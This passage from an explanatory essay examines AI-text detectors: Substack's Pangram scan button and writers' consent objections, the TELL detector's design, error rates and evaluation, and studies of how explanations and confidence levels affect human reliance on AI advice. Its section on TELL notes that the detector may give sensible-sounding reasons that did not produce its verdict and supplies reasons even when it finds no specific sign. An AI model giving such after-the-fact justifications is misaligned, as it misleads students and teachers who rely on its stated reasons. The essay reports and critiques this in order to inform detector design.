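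The partnership came about through Jasmine Sun, a writer and former Substack employee who kept urging the company's staff to try Pangram. In June, she introduced Spero to Chris Best, a Substack co-founder. Best argued that doubt about whether a post is real undermines trust in every author and threatens their livelihoods, including those of writers who use AI tools "thoughtfully". But readers can't tell from a percentage whether a writer used AI thoughtfully or carelessly.

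Meta ran into this problem with images in 2024. *What Can the Pangram AI Detector on Substack Actually Tell You?* recounts that Meta labelled a photograph of Mount Fuji "Made with AI" after the photographer, Peter Yan, had used an AI tool in Photoshop to remove a rubbish bin from it. The label literally referred to AI use, but it misled people because they had seen it on entirely generated pictures.

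Some Substack writers object to the scanning itself. Smiley opted out of AI training, partly to protect interview guests, and objects in *Why I won’t be using Pangram AI scoring* that any reader can override that choice by sending the posts to Pangram. Clearer error rates wouldn't address this objection, which is about consent. Spero disputes claims that Pangram "vacuums up" writers' data.

A scan button under every post also makes it easier to search a writer's archive until something is flagged. Substack could show the result for the whole archive beside the result for the post, so readers would see that a single flag among 1,200 clean results is weak evidence. It could also tell the author about a flag and let them reply next to it.

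### A detector that gives reasons

In *Show, Don't TELL*, Creo and Ranganath (2026) argue that a professor who gets "95% AI" from a detector can't defend an accusation at a hearing, because the number comes without reasons. Their detector, TELL, copies out the text, marks passages and gives each one a label, a reason and a score. It then gives a verdict with an explanation. In one example, it flags a text for saying that a file-sharing system uses two servers and then describing one of them as the client. A professor can check that contradiction without trusting TELL, and can also consider that students contradict themselves.

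Creo and Ranganath built TELL from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They first trained it on about 2,300 annotated examples to teach it the format. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for labels that matched the text's true origin and for reasons that another language model rated as credible. During this stage they sometimes gave TELL the right answer in advance, so that it learned what good annotations for that answer look like. This probably helped training, but it also gave the model practice in justifying a verdict that it hadn't reached itself. So TELL may give sensible reasons that didn't produce its verdict.

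On 5,000 test texts, TELL caught 63.8% of AI text at a false positive rate of 1%, better than the 15 open detectors that Creo and Ranganath compared it with. They left commercial products out of the comparison. A flag from TELL has a likelihood ratio of about 64, so it would raise a 10% suspicion that a text is AI-generated to 88%. Pangram's flags are much stronger evidence, and a school that switched from Pangram to TELL because TELL gives reasons would be accepting many more mistakes.

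Creo and Ranganath tested TELL's reasons by comparing its comments on 200 articles with comments by the five expert readers from Russell's study. Five language models judged the comments and preferred TELL's 72.3% of the time on qualities such as concreteness and plausibility. But language models may favour text by other language models, and TELL's comments were also about a quarter longer. Creo and Ranganath say they couldn't afford a test with human judges, so nobody knows whether TELL's reasons help a professor spot its mistakes.

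They also examined some of TELL's errors and often found no specific sign of AI or human writing in the text. A detector that must always give reasons will still produce some in such cases. Reporting that it found nothing specific would be more honest, and more useful to a student facing a hearing.

### Do warnings and explanations help?

Creo and Ranganath acknowledge that explanations can anchor people to a machine's answer even when it is wrong, and cite five studies. In one, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Another, by Fok and Weld, is titled *Explanations Rarely Enable Complementary Performance in AI-Advised Decision Making*.

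Confidence levels have a somewhat better record. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had people predict strangers' incomes with an AI's help. Showing the AI's confidence in each prediction led people to rely on it more when it was confident and less when it wasn't, but their final decisions were no more accurate. In Loconte's lie-detection experiment, people also followed the AI more closely when they were told it was more accurate. With AI-text detectors, producing a trustworthy confidence level may be harder than getting people to respond to it, since deBoer got "high confidence" for two contradictory results.

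Having people make their own judgment before they see a machine's advice may work better than giving them more information. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting the advice, for example by having them decide first. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked them least. The Greek teachers corrected only about half of the error in a wrong grade they had seen in advance, which also suggests that what people see first matters. A detector for schools could ask teachers to write down what they know about the essay and the student before it shows them the score. But teachers are poor at recognizing AI text by eye, so some would stick with a wrong first impression despite a correct flag.

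A fairly small trial could test this. Researchers could give teachers the same flagged essays with one of three reports: the bare percentage, the qualified statement above, or that statement shown only after the teacher had recorded a view. Some flags would be false, and every teacher would see the same drafts and student's explanation with each essay. If 40% of teachers who saw the bare percentage punished an innocent student, about 360 teachers per group would be enough to detect a fall to 30%, and the whole trial would need fewer people than the one in Greece. It would also have to count the guilty students who went unpunished, because a report could reduce false accusations just by making teachers doubt every flag.
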